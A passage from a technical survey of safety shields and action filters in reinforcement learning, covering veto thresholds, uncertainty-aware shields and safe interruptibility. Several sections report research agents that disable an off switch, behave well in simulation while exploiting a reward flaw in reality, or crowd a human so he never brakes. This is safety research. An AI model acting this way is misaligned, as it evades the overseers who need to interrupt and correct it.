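Such a predictor may still be well worth having. It misses 10 dangers in a million proposals, or a 1% chance of missing at least one danger in 1,000 steps. If its false vetoes are spread evenly along the best safe policy's path, p is about 0.01, as in the worked example, and the loss in return is at most 0.5 when D is 0.5.

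Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad a catastrophe is. Suppose an action leads to catastrophe with probability q, and the catastrophe causes a loss of C. Allowing the action has an expected loss of qC, while vetoing it gives up the advantage A. The veto is therefore better when q is greater than A/C. With A = 0.5 and C = 1,000, the designer should block an action even if its chance of catastrophe is only one in 1,000, although most actions blocked at that risk would have turned out fine.

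The low share of correct vetoes does more harm if the designer trains the agent on each veto. If every veto carried a penalty, an agent using this predictor would be penalized for about 10 safe proposals for every dangerous one.

### What happens when researchers change the threshold

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) compared risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5 in a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own color first or by making the other snake crash. Before each crossing, the shield calculated how likely each available corridor was to lead to a collision within the next 15 steps if the agent played as safely as possible afterwards. It blocked the corridors whose risk exceeded the threshold, but if all of them did, it allowed the safest one.

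The agents were deep Q-networks trained for 270,000 steps. One earned most of its reward from apples and tended to avoid the other snake. When it was penalized for each blocked corridor, it did slightly worse in training with the stricter shield setting of 0.01 than with 0.5. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

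A second agent's rewards encouraged it to cut off the opponent, a much riskier way to play. After training, each version of this agent played 1,000 games under the strict shield, regardless of the threshold it had trained with.

| Shield during training | Average reward | Wins in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.97 | 913 |
| Threshold 0.01, no penalty | 93.26 | 906 |
| Threshold 0.01, penalty for blocked actions | 97.50 | 919 |
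| Threshold 0.5, penalty for blocked actions | 96.89 | 925 |

A fifty-fold change in the training threshold had no clear effect on how well the agent and shield played together, since chance alone could explain a spread of 19 wins in 1,000 games. No version lost a game through a collision. In the games they failed to win, the opponent had collected its apples first, and false vetoes may have caused some of those losses.

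Könighofer and colleagues also describe a relative threshold, which compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action. If the lowest risk is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, the shield permits risks up to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. This always leaves at least one action, which the convergence argument requires. The relative threshold also makes the shield lenient in dangerous situations and strict in safe ones. If some action has zero risk, the shield blocks every action that has any risk.

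How far the shield looks ahead also affects its errors. A corridor may be safe for 15 steps and lead into a trap on the sixteenth, which a shield that looks only 15 steps ahead would miss. On the game's main map, the shield could look 17 steps ahead in under a second, but the computation time grew exponentially with the number of steps, so the researchers could not remove such missed dangers just by looking much further.

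Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar comparison in MiniGrid, a widely used collection of small grid worlds. The agent had to cross slippery tiles beside a field of lava. Depending on the tile, it could slip north or south with probability 0.1. It received 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. Averaged over five runs, shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both led to high rewards early in training and few falls. Without a shield, the agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

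A lower threshold makes this agent stay farther from the lava. The tenfold difference seems to have done little harm, as the bound predicts if the detour is nearly as good as the direct path. The few remaining falls are also unsurprising, because the agent can take an acceptable risk repeatedly, as in the river example.

In a second task, the agent had to reach a goal without letting an adversary catch it. The shield had a threshold of zero and was designed for an adversary that makes the worst possible moves, although the actual adversary patrolled a fixed route. The shield therefore probably blocked many safe actions. Even so, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively. So false vetoes can be common and still do little harm, at least in a small world with other routes to the goal.

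In both studies, the shields computed risks from a model of the game. The experiments show the effect of changing the threshold of a mostly accurate predictor. A learned predictor with the same threshold could do much worse.

### Predictors that estimate their own uncertainty

A learned predictor may be reliable in familiar situations and close to guessing elsewhere. If it can estimate its own uncertainty, it can be strict where it has little data and become more permissive as it learns. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) built a shield on this principle in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. The shield uses a Gaussian process to predict how the state will change after each action. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a variance, and the variance is large far from any data.

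The designer supplies a simple backup controller and a set of states from which this controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, these would be states where the pole is nearly upright and nearly still. When the agent proposes an action, the shield predicts the result of that action followed by up to N steps of the backup controller. Each prediction is an ellipsoid, a region that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield executes the proposed action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies inside the backup controller's set. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

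The tolerance, which is the risk the shield may accept at one step, sets the size of the ellipsoids. They extend 2.33 standard deviations from the center at a tolerance of 0.01 and 3.72 at 0.0001. Larger ellipsoids reach the edge of the safe region sooner, so the shield misses fewer dangers but makes more false vetoes. More data reduces the variance and shrinks the ellipsoids, which can reduce false vetoes without a higher tolerance.

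The shield calculates the ellipsoids directly because measuring low risks by simulation takes many runs. A shield would need about 46,000 simulated runs without a failure to establish with 99% confidence that an action's risk is below 0.0001, according to a formula that Goodall and Belardinelli take from earlier work, and it would have to repeat these runs at every step.

Under their safety bound, a system that starts in the backup controller's set stays safe with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the tolerances over all steps. With a tolerance of 0.0001 per step and episodes of 1,000 steps, that probability is at least 0.90. For tasks with no fixed end, the tolerance can shrink over time so that the sum stays finite.

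The bound rests on strong assumptions. The true dynamics must respond smoothly to small changes, and random disturbances must stay within known limits. The Gaussian process must be calibrated, meaning its errors stay within a fixed multiple of its estimated uncertainty. The predicted states must also be close to normally distributed. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this last assumption on 5,000 simulated states per step. The cart-pole predictions passed at most of the steps they report, but predictions in the obstacle-avoidance tasks failed the skewness test at every step from the twelfth to the twentieth. They consider the departures from normality mostly negligible, which may be true near the center of the distribution, but a tolerance of 0.0001 concerns the extreme tail. The simulated states also came from the learned model, so the test cannot show whether that model matches the environment.

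The argument about the ellipsoids also has a gap. Their size is based on a one-dimensional normal distribution, but the cart-pole has four dimensions. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid that extends 3.72 standard deviations contains about 99.2% of the distribution. It would have to be about 30% wider to contain the 99.99% needed for the proof. The practical effect may be small, because the probability of crossing any single flat boundary stays within the tolerance.

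Goodall and Belardinelli compared their method with several others on ten tasks, with five runs each. Dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS) also has a backup controller, but it uses the exact dynamics and ran without noise. Neither CPO (the constrained method from the Safety Gymnasium experiments) nor PPO-Lagrangian (which adjusts a penalty for violations during training) uses a shield. The table gives the average return for four of the tasks, with the measured probability of staying safe at the end of training in brackets.

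| Task | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving at a target speed | 30.7 (1.000) | 65.1 (1.000) | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Drive a weak car up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3 (1.000) | 81.2 (1.000) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Reach a target past a badly placed obstacle | 22.9 (1.000) | 20.2 (1.000) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
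| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | 1,000 (1.000) | 1,000 (1.000) | 1,005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

By the end of training, the Gaussian-process shield had a perfect safety record on all ten tasks. Earlier in training, it missed some dangers and violations occurred, because the model was not yet calibrated. The guarantee does not cover this early stage, when the agent had learned the least.

On the pole-balancing task, the shielded agent earned about a fifth as much reward as CPO. The shield's theoretical bound on the safety probability there is 0.98, the same probability that CPO achieved in practice. The shield was far more cautious than its own target required, probably because it vetoes every action from which its simple backup controller cannot recover, even if a better controller could. However, CPO offered no comparable guarantee, and a designer could not have known in advance that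 it would do so well.

On the hopping task, the shield intervened at every step, replacing all of the agent's actions with the backup controller's. The robot stood safely for all 1,000 steps and collected the full reward for staying upright, so the return and the safety score both look excellent even though none of the agent's actions reached the environment. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the set of states in which it is known to be safe.

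### Setting the error rate with calibration data

Conformal prediction is another way to control errors, and it works with any scoring model, including a neural network. Suppose a designer has 99 recorded dangers that were left out of the predictor's training data. The designer sorts their danger scores and sets the threshold at the fifth lowest, so the predictor vetoes any action with that score or higher. If a new danger comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The predictor misses it only if its score takes one of the lowest five places, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%.

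*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies this method to a robot that must not spill a bottle's contents. A learned model predicts what will happen during a short sequence of actions, and a second component estimates the probability of a spill at each predicted step. The shield accepts the sequence only if the highest estimate is below the threshold. The method is calibrated on sequences that actually caused spills, and it keeps the probability of accepting another such sequence at or below a chosen level α.

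This guarantee limits missed dangers but not false vetoes. A poor spill predictor will give some real spills very low scores, and catching them requires a threshold so low that the shield blocks nearly everything. The guarantee also depends on new dangers resembling the recorded ones, which becomes doubtful as learning changes the agent's behavior.

Other methods recalibrate while the system runs. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) estimates a distance Γ such that the true next state lies within Γ of the predicted one with probability at least 1 − δ. If the safety margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, an action with a predicted margin above LΓ leads to a safe next state with at least that probability. For a robot whose margin is its distance from a wall, L is 1, so with Γ = 0.2 meters the shield would require a predicted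 distance of more than 0.2 meters. This guarantee covers only one step, and even a safe next state may leave the agent unable to avoid failure later.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the filter's threshold after each observed error. Over a long run, the filter's lower bound on the next safety value is wrong at most a fraction α of the time, plus a term that shrinks toward zero. Because this limits only the average error rate, the errors can cluster, perhaps all in the same dangerous situation. The safety value is also a learned approximation, so a correct bound on it does not guarantee that the system is safe. If the agent is still learning, changing the threshold violates the condition that the predictor stay fixed, so the convergence argument no longer applies.

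A designer can also limit which kind of error the learned component can cause. Conventional filters based on control barrier functions (mathematical conditions that keep a system inside a safe set) make the smallest correction that works now, even if it leads to larger corrections later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) keeps those conditions and adds a neural network that estimates how much correction will be needed in the future. In 100 collision-avoidance tests, this cut average intervention effort by about half. Under the method's assumptions, a bad estimate cannot make the system unsafe, but it can reduce performance, and the theory does not guarantee that the new filter will outperform a conventional one.

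## Should the agent learn from the action it proposed or the one executed?

When a predictor replaces the agent's proposed action, the agent could credit the outcome to either action. The agent's policy chose the proposed action, but the executed one produced the reward and next state. The designer must decide which action's value estimate to update, and this affects whether the agent learns to account for the predictor or learns as if there were none.

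### Ways to credit a replaced action

In the shielding design of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent always learns from the executed action and its reward. They describe two ways to handle a vetoed proposal. The agent can assign it a negative reward, which teaches the agent that the proposed action is bad without executing it. Or the agent can assign it the reward for the executed action, which teaches the agent that proposing the unsafe action is as good as proposing its replacement.

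In the three-action example with the shortcut as the fallback, crediting the proposed action with the result makes proposing the jump worth 10, as in the filtered environment, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing it. With a punishment of −5, the agent's estimate for the jump approaches −5, and it learns to propose the shortcut instead.

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training, whether the agent is punished for vetoed proposals or credits them with the reward that follows. If it credits them, they can be part of an optimal policy. Punishment discourages them, but the final policy may still include them. For example, if the agent loses 10 points for every safe action in some state and only 5 for a vetoed one, the vetoed action will look best.

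The agent can also leave the estimate for the vetoed proposal unchanged. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of record that an agent can learn from after a veto. The last column counts the general-purpose methods in their survey that replace or project actions. Another four methods fall outside these categories.

| What the agent records | What happens to the estimate for the vetoed proposal | Methods |
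|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, reward received | Moves toward the value of the fallback | 5 |
| Proposed action, reward received minus a penalty | Moves toward the value of the fallback minus the penalty | 6 |
| Executed action, reward received | Stays the same | 2 |
| Executed action with its reward, and proposed action with a penalty | Moves toward the value of the fallback minus the penalty | 0 |

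Krasowski and colleagues expect proposed actions to suit on-policy algorithms, which learn from the behavior of their current policy, because a fallback action does not come from that policy. Executed actions should suit off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn from an action regardless of what chose it. This helps a designer choose data the algorithm can accept, but not predict which policy the algorithm will converge to.

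### Learning under interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studied this question for a human who sometimes takes control of an agent. In its example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and a robot that takes the interruptions into account learns to stay inside, even though its designers wanted it to carry boxes.

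Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted during training, it learns to act as if it will never be interrupted again. They compare Q-learning with Sarsa, which moves Q(s, a) toward r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action executed in the next state. Q-learning instead uses the maximum of Q(s′, ·) over all actions.

If a person interrupts the agent in the next state, Sarsa's target contains the value of the action that the interruption imposes, while Q-learning's target still contains the value of the best action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also prove that Safe Sarsa, a slightly modified version of Sarsa, is safely interruptible. It draws the next action a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the imposed action.

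The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. If a person interrupted the robot every time it went out in the rain, it could never learn what carrying boxes in the rain is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let each interruption fail with a small probability that shrinks over time. For example, their theorem allows a failure probability of c/√n on the nth visit to a state, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. About 200 of the first 10,000 interruptions in a state would fail with c = 1, and about 2 with c = 0.01.

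A few failures may be acceptable if they only leave a robot out in the rain, but they are much harder to accept if the predictor is meant to keep the robot from driving off a cliff.

### The modified-action decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to any rule that changes an agent's actions. A modified-action Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with one extra function,

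P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without modification, this is just π(a|s). A veto moves the probability of each unsafe action to its fallback. For instance, if the agent proposes the jump with probability 0.7 and the shortcut with probability 0.3, and the shortcut is the fallback, the environment receives the shortcut with probability 1.

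Langlois and Everitt call the agent's own policy the virtual policy and the resulting behavior the empirical policy. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network or uses a simulation to test how the policy would act elsewhere. It also covers unintended changes, such as damage to a robot's motors.

An agent can avoid having its actions modified in two ways. It can move toward states where modifications are rarer or reduce its reward less, perhaps by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a reason to do this an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also change its policy so that the rule doesn't modify its current action, and they call a reason to do that an adversarial policy incentive. Despite the name, this behavior may be harmless. For example, an agent responds to a policy incentive when it proposes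 the shortcut because the predictor would veto the jump.

### Which policy each objective selects

Learning algorithms differ in the objective their final policy must satisfy. In an ordinary Markov decision process, several common objectives select the same optimal policies. Langlois and Everitt show that these objectives can select different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

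Reward maximization selects the policy with the highest expected return while the modifications are in place. Evolution strategies pursue this objective by trying variations of a policy and favoring those that score well. They respond to any effect of the modifications on the return, so the agent has both a state incentive and a policy incentive.

Q-learning is based on Bellman optimality, which requires the action values to satisfy

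Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

and the policy to choose the action with the highest value. P_A does not appear in this equation, so its solution is the optimal policy for the environment without modifications. The agent has neither incentive. It also has no reason to avoid damaging itself if the damage only changes which of its actions get carried out.

Sarsa is based on the value of a policy. This objective replaces the maximum in the equation with the value of the next action a′, which the designer can draw from either of two policies. In the virtual policy value objective, a′ comes from the agent's own policy. The solution is again an optimal policy for the unmodified environment, and the agent has neither incentive.

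In the empirical policy value objective, a′ is the action the environment receives. For any fixed policy, this gives the true value of executing an action now, given that later actions may be modified. But the agent chooses its current action by comparing the values of executing each one, as if no veto could happen at this step. It therefore has a state incentive but no policy incentive.

The empirical objective may not have a solution. Langlois and Everitt prove this with an example that has one state and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 earns 2 and ends the episode, action 2 loses 2 and ends it, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. A supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy always chooses action 3. As long as the policy sometimes chooses action 1, action 3 has the highest value, so the agent should always choose it. Once it does, the supervisor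 replaces its next choice with action 2, so the value of action 3 drops to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and action 1 becomes the best. No policy always chooses the action that has the highest value under that policy, so the agent has nothing to converge to.

### Convergence and experiments

Langlois and Everitt prove convergence for algorithms that keep their values in a table and learn from executed actions. Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the unmodified environment if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, converges to the same values if its random exploration also fades over time. Empirical Sarsa, which uses the executed next action, converges under these conditions if its objective has a solution.

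Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet it ends up with the same values as Q-learning. This rules out an earlier hypothesis that off-policy algorithms ignore modifications and on-policy algorithms adapt to them.

In their main experiment, the agent first chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it got the other one. In either place, it could complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent entered reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor made the agent abort the real task, with a penalty of 3 points.

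Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The expected rewards in the table follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
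| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept attempting an exploit that the supervisor always blocked. They could learn that it was worth 3 because the agents chose randomly 10% of the time during training, so in about 7% of its tests the supervisor saw a different action and let the agent proceed. Empirical Sarsa anticipated the veto in reality and chose the simulation, where nobody intervened. The simulation earned less than completing the real task honestly, which has an expected reward of 1.8.

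The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave well in the simulation and exploit the reward function's flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. Their argument is good if someone reviews the vetoes and can correct the reward, but otherwise the agent keeps failing.

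In one of two smaller grid-world experiments, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its later actions would then be random. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Those trained with Empirical Sarsa or the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. No algorithm produced the right behavior in both experiments, because each treats a supervisor's intervention and the effects of whisky as the same kind of modification to the agent's actions.

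Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, on a problem with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The modification favored whichever actions the policy made least likely. REINFORCE ended with an expected reward of −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. It behaved unlike any of the other algorithms, and Langlois and Everitt leave a precise explanation to future work.

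### Two meanings of an action value

Oh and colleagues conclude that Q-learning with a perfect filter can reach the best safe policy, while Langlois and Everitt conclude that Q-learning ignores modifications to its actions and solves the environment as if there were none. Both are right, because Oh and colleagues' agent learns from the action it proposed, while Langlois and Everitt's learns from the action executed.

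In the filtered environment, the agent records its proposals, so Q(s, a) is the expected return from proposing a, including the effect of any replacement the predictor makes. In the modified-action process, the agent records executed actions, so Q(s, a) is the expected return from executing a. Q-learning then assumes the agent can execute whichever action has the highest value.

Langlois and Everitt make the same point about the whisky. A Q-learning agent that recorded the action it had chosen before the whisky took effect would learn that drinking makes the goal harder to reach. Recording the chosen action only works if the modification depends on what the policy does in the current state. The supervisor in their main experiment based its decision on how the policy behaved in the simulation, so the same proposed action could have different results in reality as the rest of the policy changed.

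Several recent works recommend recording executed actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for the critic, the part of an algorithm that estimates values, because a critic trained on proposed actions would assign outcomes to actions that never happened. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a critic trained on executed actions estimates the values of the filtered policy. This holds only if the next action in the update also comes from the filtered policy, as in Empirical Sarsa. If the update instead takes a maximum over all actions, the critic learns the values of the environment without the filter from the same records.

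The objection to recording proposed actions is strongest when someone will use the learned values without the filter. A value of 10 for the jump is correct while the predictor replaces the jump with the shortcut, but badly misleading once the predictor is removed. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) found that robots trained with a filter and the SAC algorithm collided in 98% of episodes without the filter. The paper explains that such algorithms can overvalue unsafe proposals whose consequences the filter corrected. Its method learns only from executed actions and never takes a maximum over actions missing from its records. The system in *FAITH* (2026) keeps its filter in use and learns from proposed actions, which lets the policy adapt to the filter's interventions.

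Recording only executed actions creates a different problem if the predictor never misses a danger. The agent never executes the jump, so its estimate for the jump never changes. If that estimate started at 0, the agent will settle on the shortcut. If it started at 20, the agent will propose the jump forever, even though it receives the shortcut's reward of 10 each time. With a neural network, the result depends on how it extrapolates from safe actions to unsafe ones. The theorem for Q-learning does not apply, because it requires the agent to keep executing every action.

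One solution is to leave vetoed actions out of the comparison. Krasowski and colleagues describe this for deep Q-networks with masking, where the maximum in the update is taken only over the actions permitted in the next state. The untested estimate for the jump then has no effect, and the agent can learn the best permitted policy from executed actions alone. But the algorithm needs to know all the permitted actions in the next state, and a predictor that only evaluates the proposed action doesn't provide them.

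### An example with two branches

Suppose an agent that does not discount later rewards has to choose between two branches, B and C. In B, an unsafe action earns a reward of 12, but the predictor replaces it with an action that earns 10. In C, a safe action earns 11. The agent may have learned that the unsafe action is worth 12 from a few times when the predictor failed to block it, or from experience before the designer added the predictor.

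| How the agent learns | Value of the unsafe action | Value of branch B | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning from executed actions | 12 | 12 | B | 10 |
| Q-learning from proposed actions | 10 | 10 | C | 11 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 12 | 10 | C | 11 |

An agent that uses Q-learning on executed actions goes to B, proposes the unsafe action there and gets 10. Its value estimates can be perfectly accurate for an environment without the predictor, and more training would not change its choice. If it instead learns from the actions it proposed, its value for B accounts for the veto, so it goes to C and gets 11.

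Orseau and Armstrong use a similar example in their proof about Sarsa. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying in one state forever is worth 1.8. Leaving is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if at least half of the interruptions succeed. Sarsa then learns to stay, even though leaving would be better without interruptions.

Empirical Sarsa and Q-learning from proposals can learn different policies. Suppose the fallback in B is worth only 5, but B also has a safe action worth 11.5. Empirical Sarsa still values the unsafe action at 12 and would propose it in B. The predictor would replace it with the fallback, so Empirical Sarsa values B at 5 and sends the agent to C for 11. Q-learning from proposals learns that proposing the unsafe action is worth 5 and proposing the safe one is worth 11.5, so it finds the best safe policy. Q-learning from executed actions sends the agent to B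 to take the unsafe action, but the predictor replaces it and the agent gets 5.

### A reason to avoid vetoes

In the original example, the agent that learns from its proposals goes to C because a veto makes B less valuable. For the same reason, it has an incentive to prefer any state where vetoes reduce its return less. In general, an agent needs this incentive to be optimal under vetoes, because the best state to go to depends on which actions the predictor will allow there.

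The incentive is harmless if the filter is perfect. The filter then blocks only unsafe actions, so the agent avoids vetoes by going where safe actions earn more, as the best safe policy would. With an imperfect predictor, the agent may also learn to go where the predictor fails. Suppose C offers its reward of 11 through an unsafe action that the predictor misses. The agent has the same reason as before to choose C, and if the reward leaves out the harm, it cannot learn from experience that this is a mistake. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a learned filter.

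The agent can also create situations where nobody intervenes. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, the passenger in the front car, sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car gets more reward for driving fast and a small penalty for following too closely, so it learns to stay close enough that Adam never brakes. Adam then cannot slow down safely when the road is snowy.

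Q-learning from executed actions avoids this problem for a single agent. El Mhamdi and colleagues explain that, for a given state and executed action, the reward and next state do not depend on how often interruptions happen. This no longer holds when several agents learn separately and each sees only its own actions. Adam's braking is then part of the environment that Bob's car learns from, whichever of its own actions the car records. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that the agents can correct for this by discarding experiences affected by interruptions, if they can detect every interruption.

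Teaching an agent to ignore its predictor is also a problem when the reward function is wrong. Orseau and Armstrong assume that it is correct, so the policy that ignores interruptions is the one the designer wants. In the three-action example, the reward does not account for the catastrophe, so an agent that ignores the predictor learns to propose the jump. A large enough penalty could correct this, but the agent would have to experience the catastrophe to learn from it, which is what the predictor is supposed to prevent.

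## What does replacing an action do to the policy gradient?

When a predictor replaces unsafe actions with the nearest safe one, the policy gradient can vanish. The agent then stays safe but gets no signal about how to improve its proposals. This problem arises with continuous actions such as steering angles, where the agent learns from the effects of small changes to its proposals. Crediting the proposed action lets Q-learning reach the best safe policy under a perfect filter, but it does not keep the policy gradient from vanishing.

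### Action aliasing on a number line

Suppose an action is a single number and actions up to 1 are safe. If the policy proposes 3, the predictor replaces it with 1. It would also replace 2.9 or 3.1 with 1, and the reward and next state would be the same. This is an example of action aliasing, where several proposals lead to the same executed action, so the agent cannot distinguish them by their outcomes.

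Let φ(u) be the executed action when the policy proposes u, which here is the smaller of u and 1. If executing a earns r(a), the slope of the reward with respect to the proposal is

r′(φ(u)) · φ′(u).

The factor φ′(u) is 1 below the limit and 0 above it, so the slope at u = 3 is zero for any reward function.

This does no harm if 1 is the best safe action. But if the reward is −(a − 0.5)², the best action is 0.5, and the agent with the predictor keeps executing 1. Without the predictor, the slope at 3 would be −5 and the agent would quickly lower its proposal.

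Random exploration helps a little. If the proposals follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, about 2.3% fall below 1 and show that lower actions earn more. The expected slope with respect to the mean is then about −0.006, roughly a thousandth of its value without the predictor.

When an action has several dimensions, replacing it may remove only part of the gradient. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that, under standard regularity conditions, the gradient of the executed action equals the gradient of the proposed action multiplied by a matrix M. If the safe set has flat boundaries, M = NNᵀ, where the columns of N are mutually perpendicular unit vectors along the boundary. For example, suppose an action has two components and only the first is limited to 1. The predictor turns the proposal (3, 2) into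 (1, 2), and M keeps changes to the second component but deletes changes to the first. M is then rank-deficient, meaning that it loses at least one direction. In a corner where both components are at a limit, M is zero.

An algorithm that leaves out M generally gets a biased gradient. For instance, if the reward keeps rising beyond 1, the critic's slope at the executed action is positive, so the algorithm keeps raising a proposal that is already too high. The executed action stays the same, but the update may worsen proposals in other states because they depend on the same network parameters.

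Gros and colleagues also warn against projecting the action that Q-learning rates highest onto the safe set, because the closest safe action may be much worse than one farther away. They recommend searching the safe set for the action with the highest value instead.

### The filter in the environment or in the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to build a projecting filter into training. If the filter is part of the environment, the learning algorithm is unchanged and the critic learns the values of proposed actions. If the filter is part of the policy, the projection becomes the last layer of the policy network. The critic then learns the values of executed actions, and the algorithm differentiates through the projection.

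The optimal values are provably the same whether the filter is treated as part of the agent or part of the environment. The proof assumes that each state has a convex, nonempty set of safe actions, so there is exactly one nearest safe action, and that the filter changes only unsafe actions. In both designs, the policy proposes an action, the filter projects it and the environment responds, so the same policy earns the same return. Every safe policy is also available in both, because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged. However, the proof has limited practical use because algorithms rarely find an optimal policy when states and actions are continuous.

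Action aliasing affects learning differently in the two designs. With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic gives the proposals 1, 2 and 3 the same value, so its slope between them is zero. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. A neural network rarely learns perfectly equal values, and its errors may leave a slope that helps the agent escape the flat region. With the filter in the policy, the critic only needs to learn the values of safe actions. But M enters the gradient calculation directly, so no critic can recover the lost directions.

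These differences mainly concern deterministic policies, which always propose the same action in a given state. With a stochastic policy, projection also concentrates probability on the boundary. In the normal distribution above, 97.7% of the proposals end up at exactly 1, so the executed actions have no ordinary probability density to differentiate. Gros and colleagues show that the gradient is still unbiased if the algorithm combines the log-probability of the proposed action with the advantage of the executed one. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs make identical updates if the critic estimates only state values.

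### Penalizing the correction

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction. On the number line, the penalty for proposing u > 1 is w(u − 1)², where the weight w sets its strength. Its slope at 3 is 2w(3 − 1) = 4w, so the agent now gains by lowering its proposal. The slope shrinks near the limit and is only 0.2w at 1.1. The penalty therefore moves the agent only as far as the boundary. Exploration can then move it below 1, where the slope of the reward leads it to 0.5.

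With a perfect filter, the penalty does not change the best executed return. Let R* be the return of the best safe policy. The penalty never adds reward, so no policy can score more than R* after the penalty. A policy that proposes the best safe actions itself needs no corrections and reaches this maximum. Any policy that reaches it must have an executed return of R* and incur no penalties. This holds for every positive w.

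The argument also requires a policy class that can propose the best safe action directly. A normal distribution with a fixed spread cannot propose exactly 1 every time. If 1 is the best safe action, the penalty moves the average proposal below 1 because this reduces corrections, and the executed return falls.

When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the directions that M deletes. Some researchers instead add the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the policy's training loss. This term depends only on the current action and cannot push proposals past the boundary into the interior of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second critic that estimates all the penalties following a proposal. This critic can move proposals into the interior if actions near the boundary tend to require corrections later.

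### Comparing the designs on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested these methods on a pendulum, a simulated quadrotor, a navigation task with obstacles, and the control of a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows the average return over seven training runs for one of the algorithms, TD3, which is an actor-critic method with a deterministic policy. Each remedy's result uses the best of four weights. Values closer to zero are better.

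| Design with TD3 | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Building energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| Filter in environment, reward penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Filter in policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| Filter in policy, distance loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
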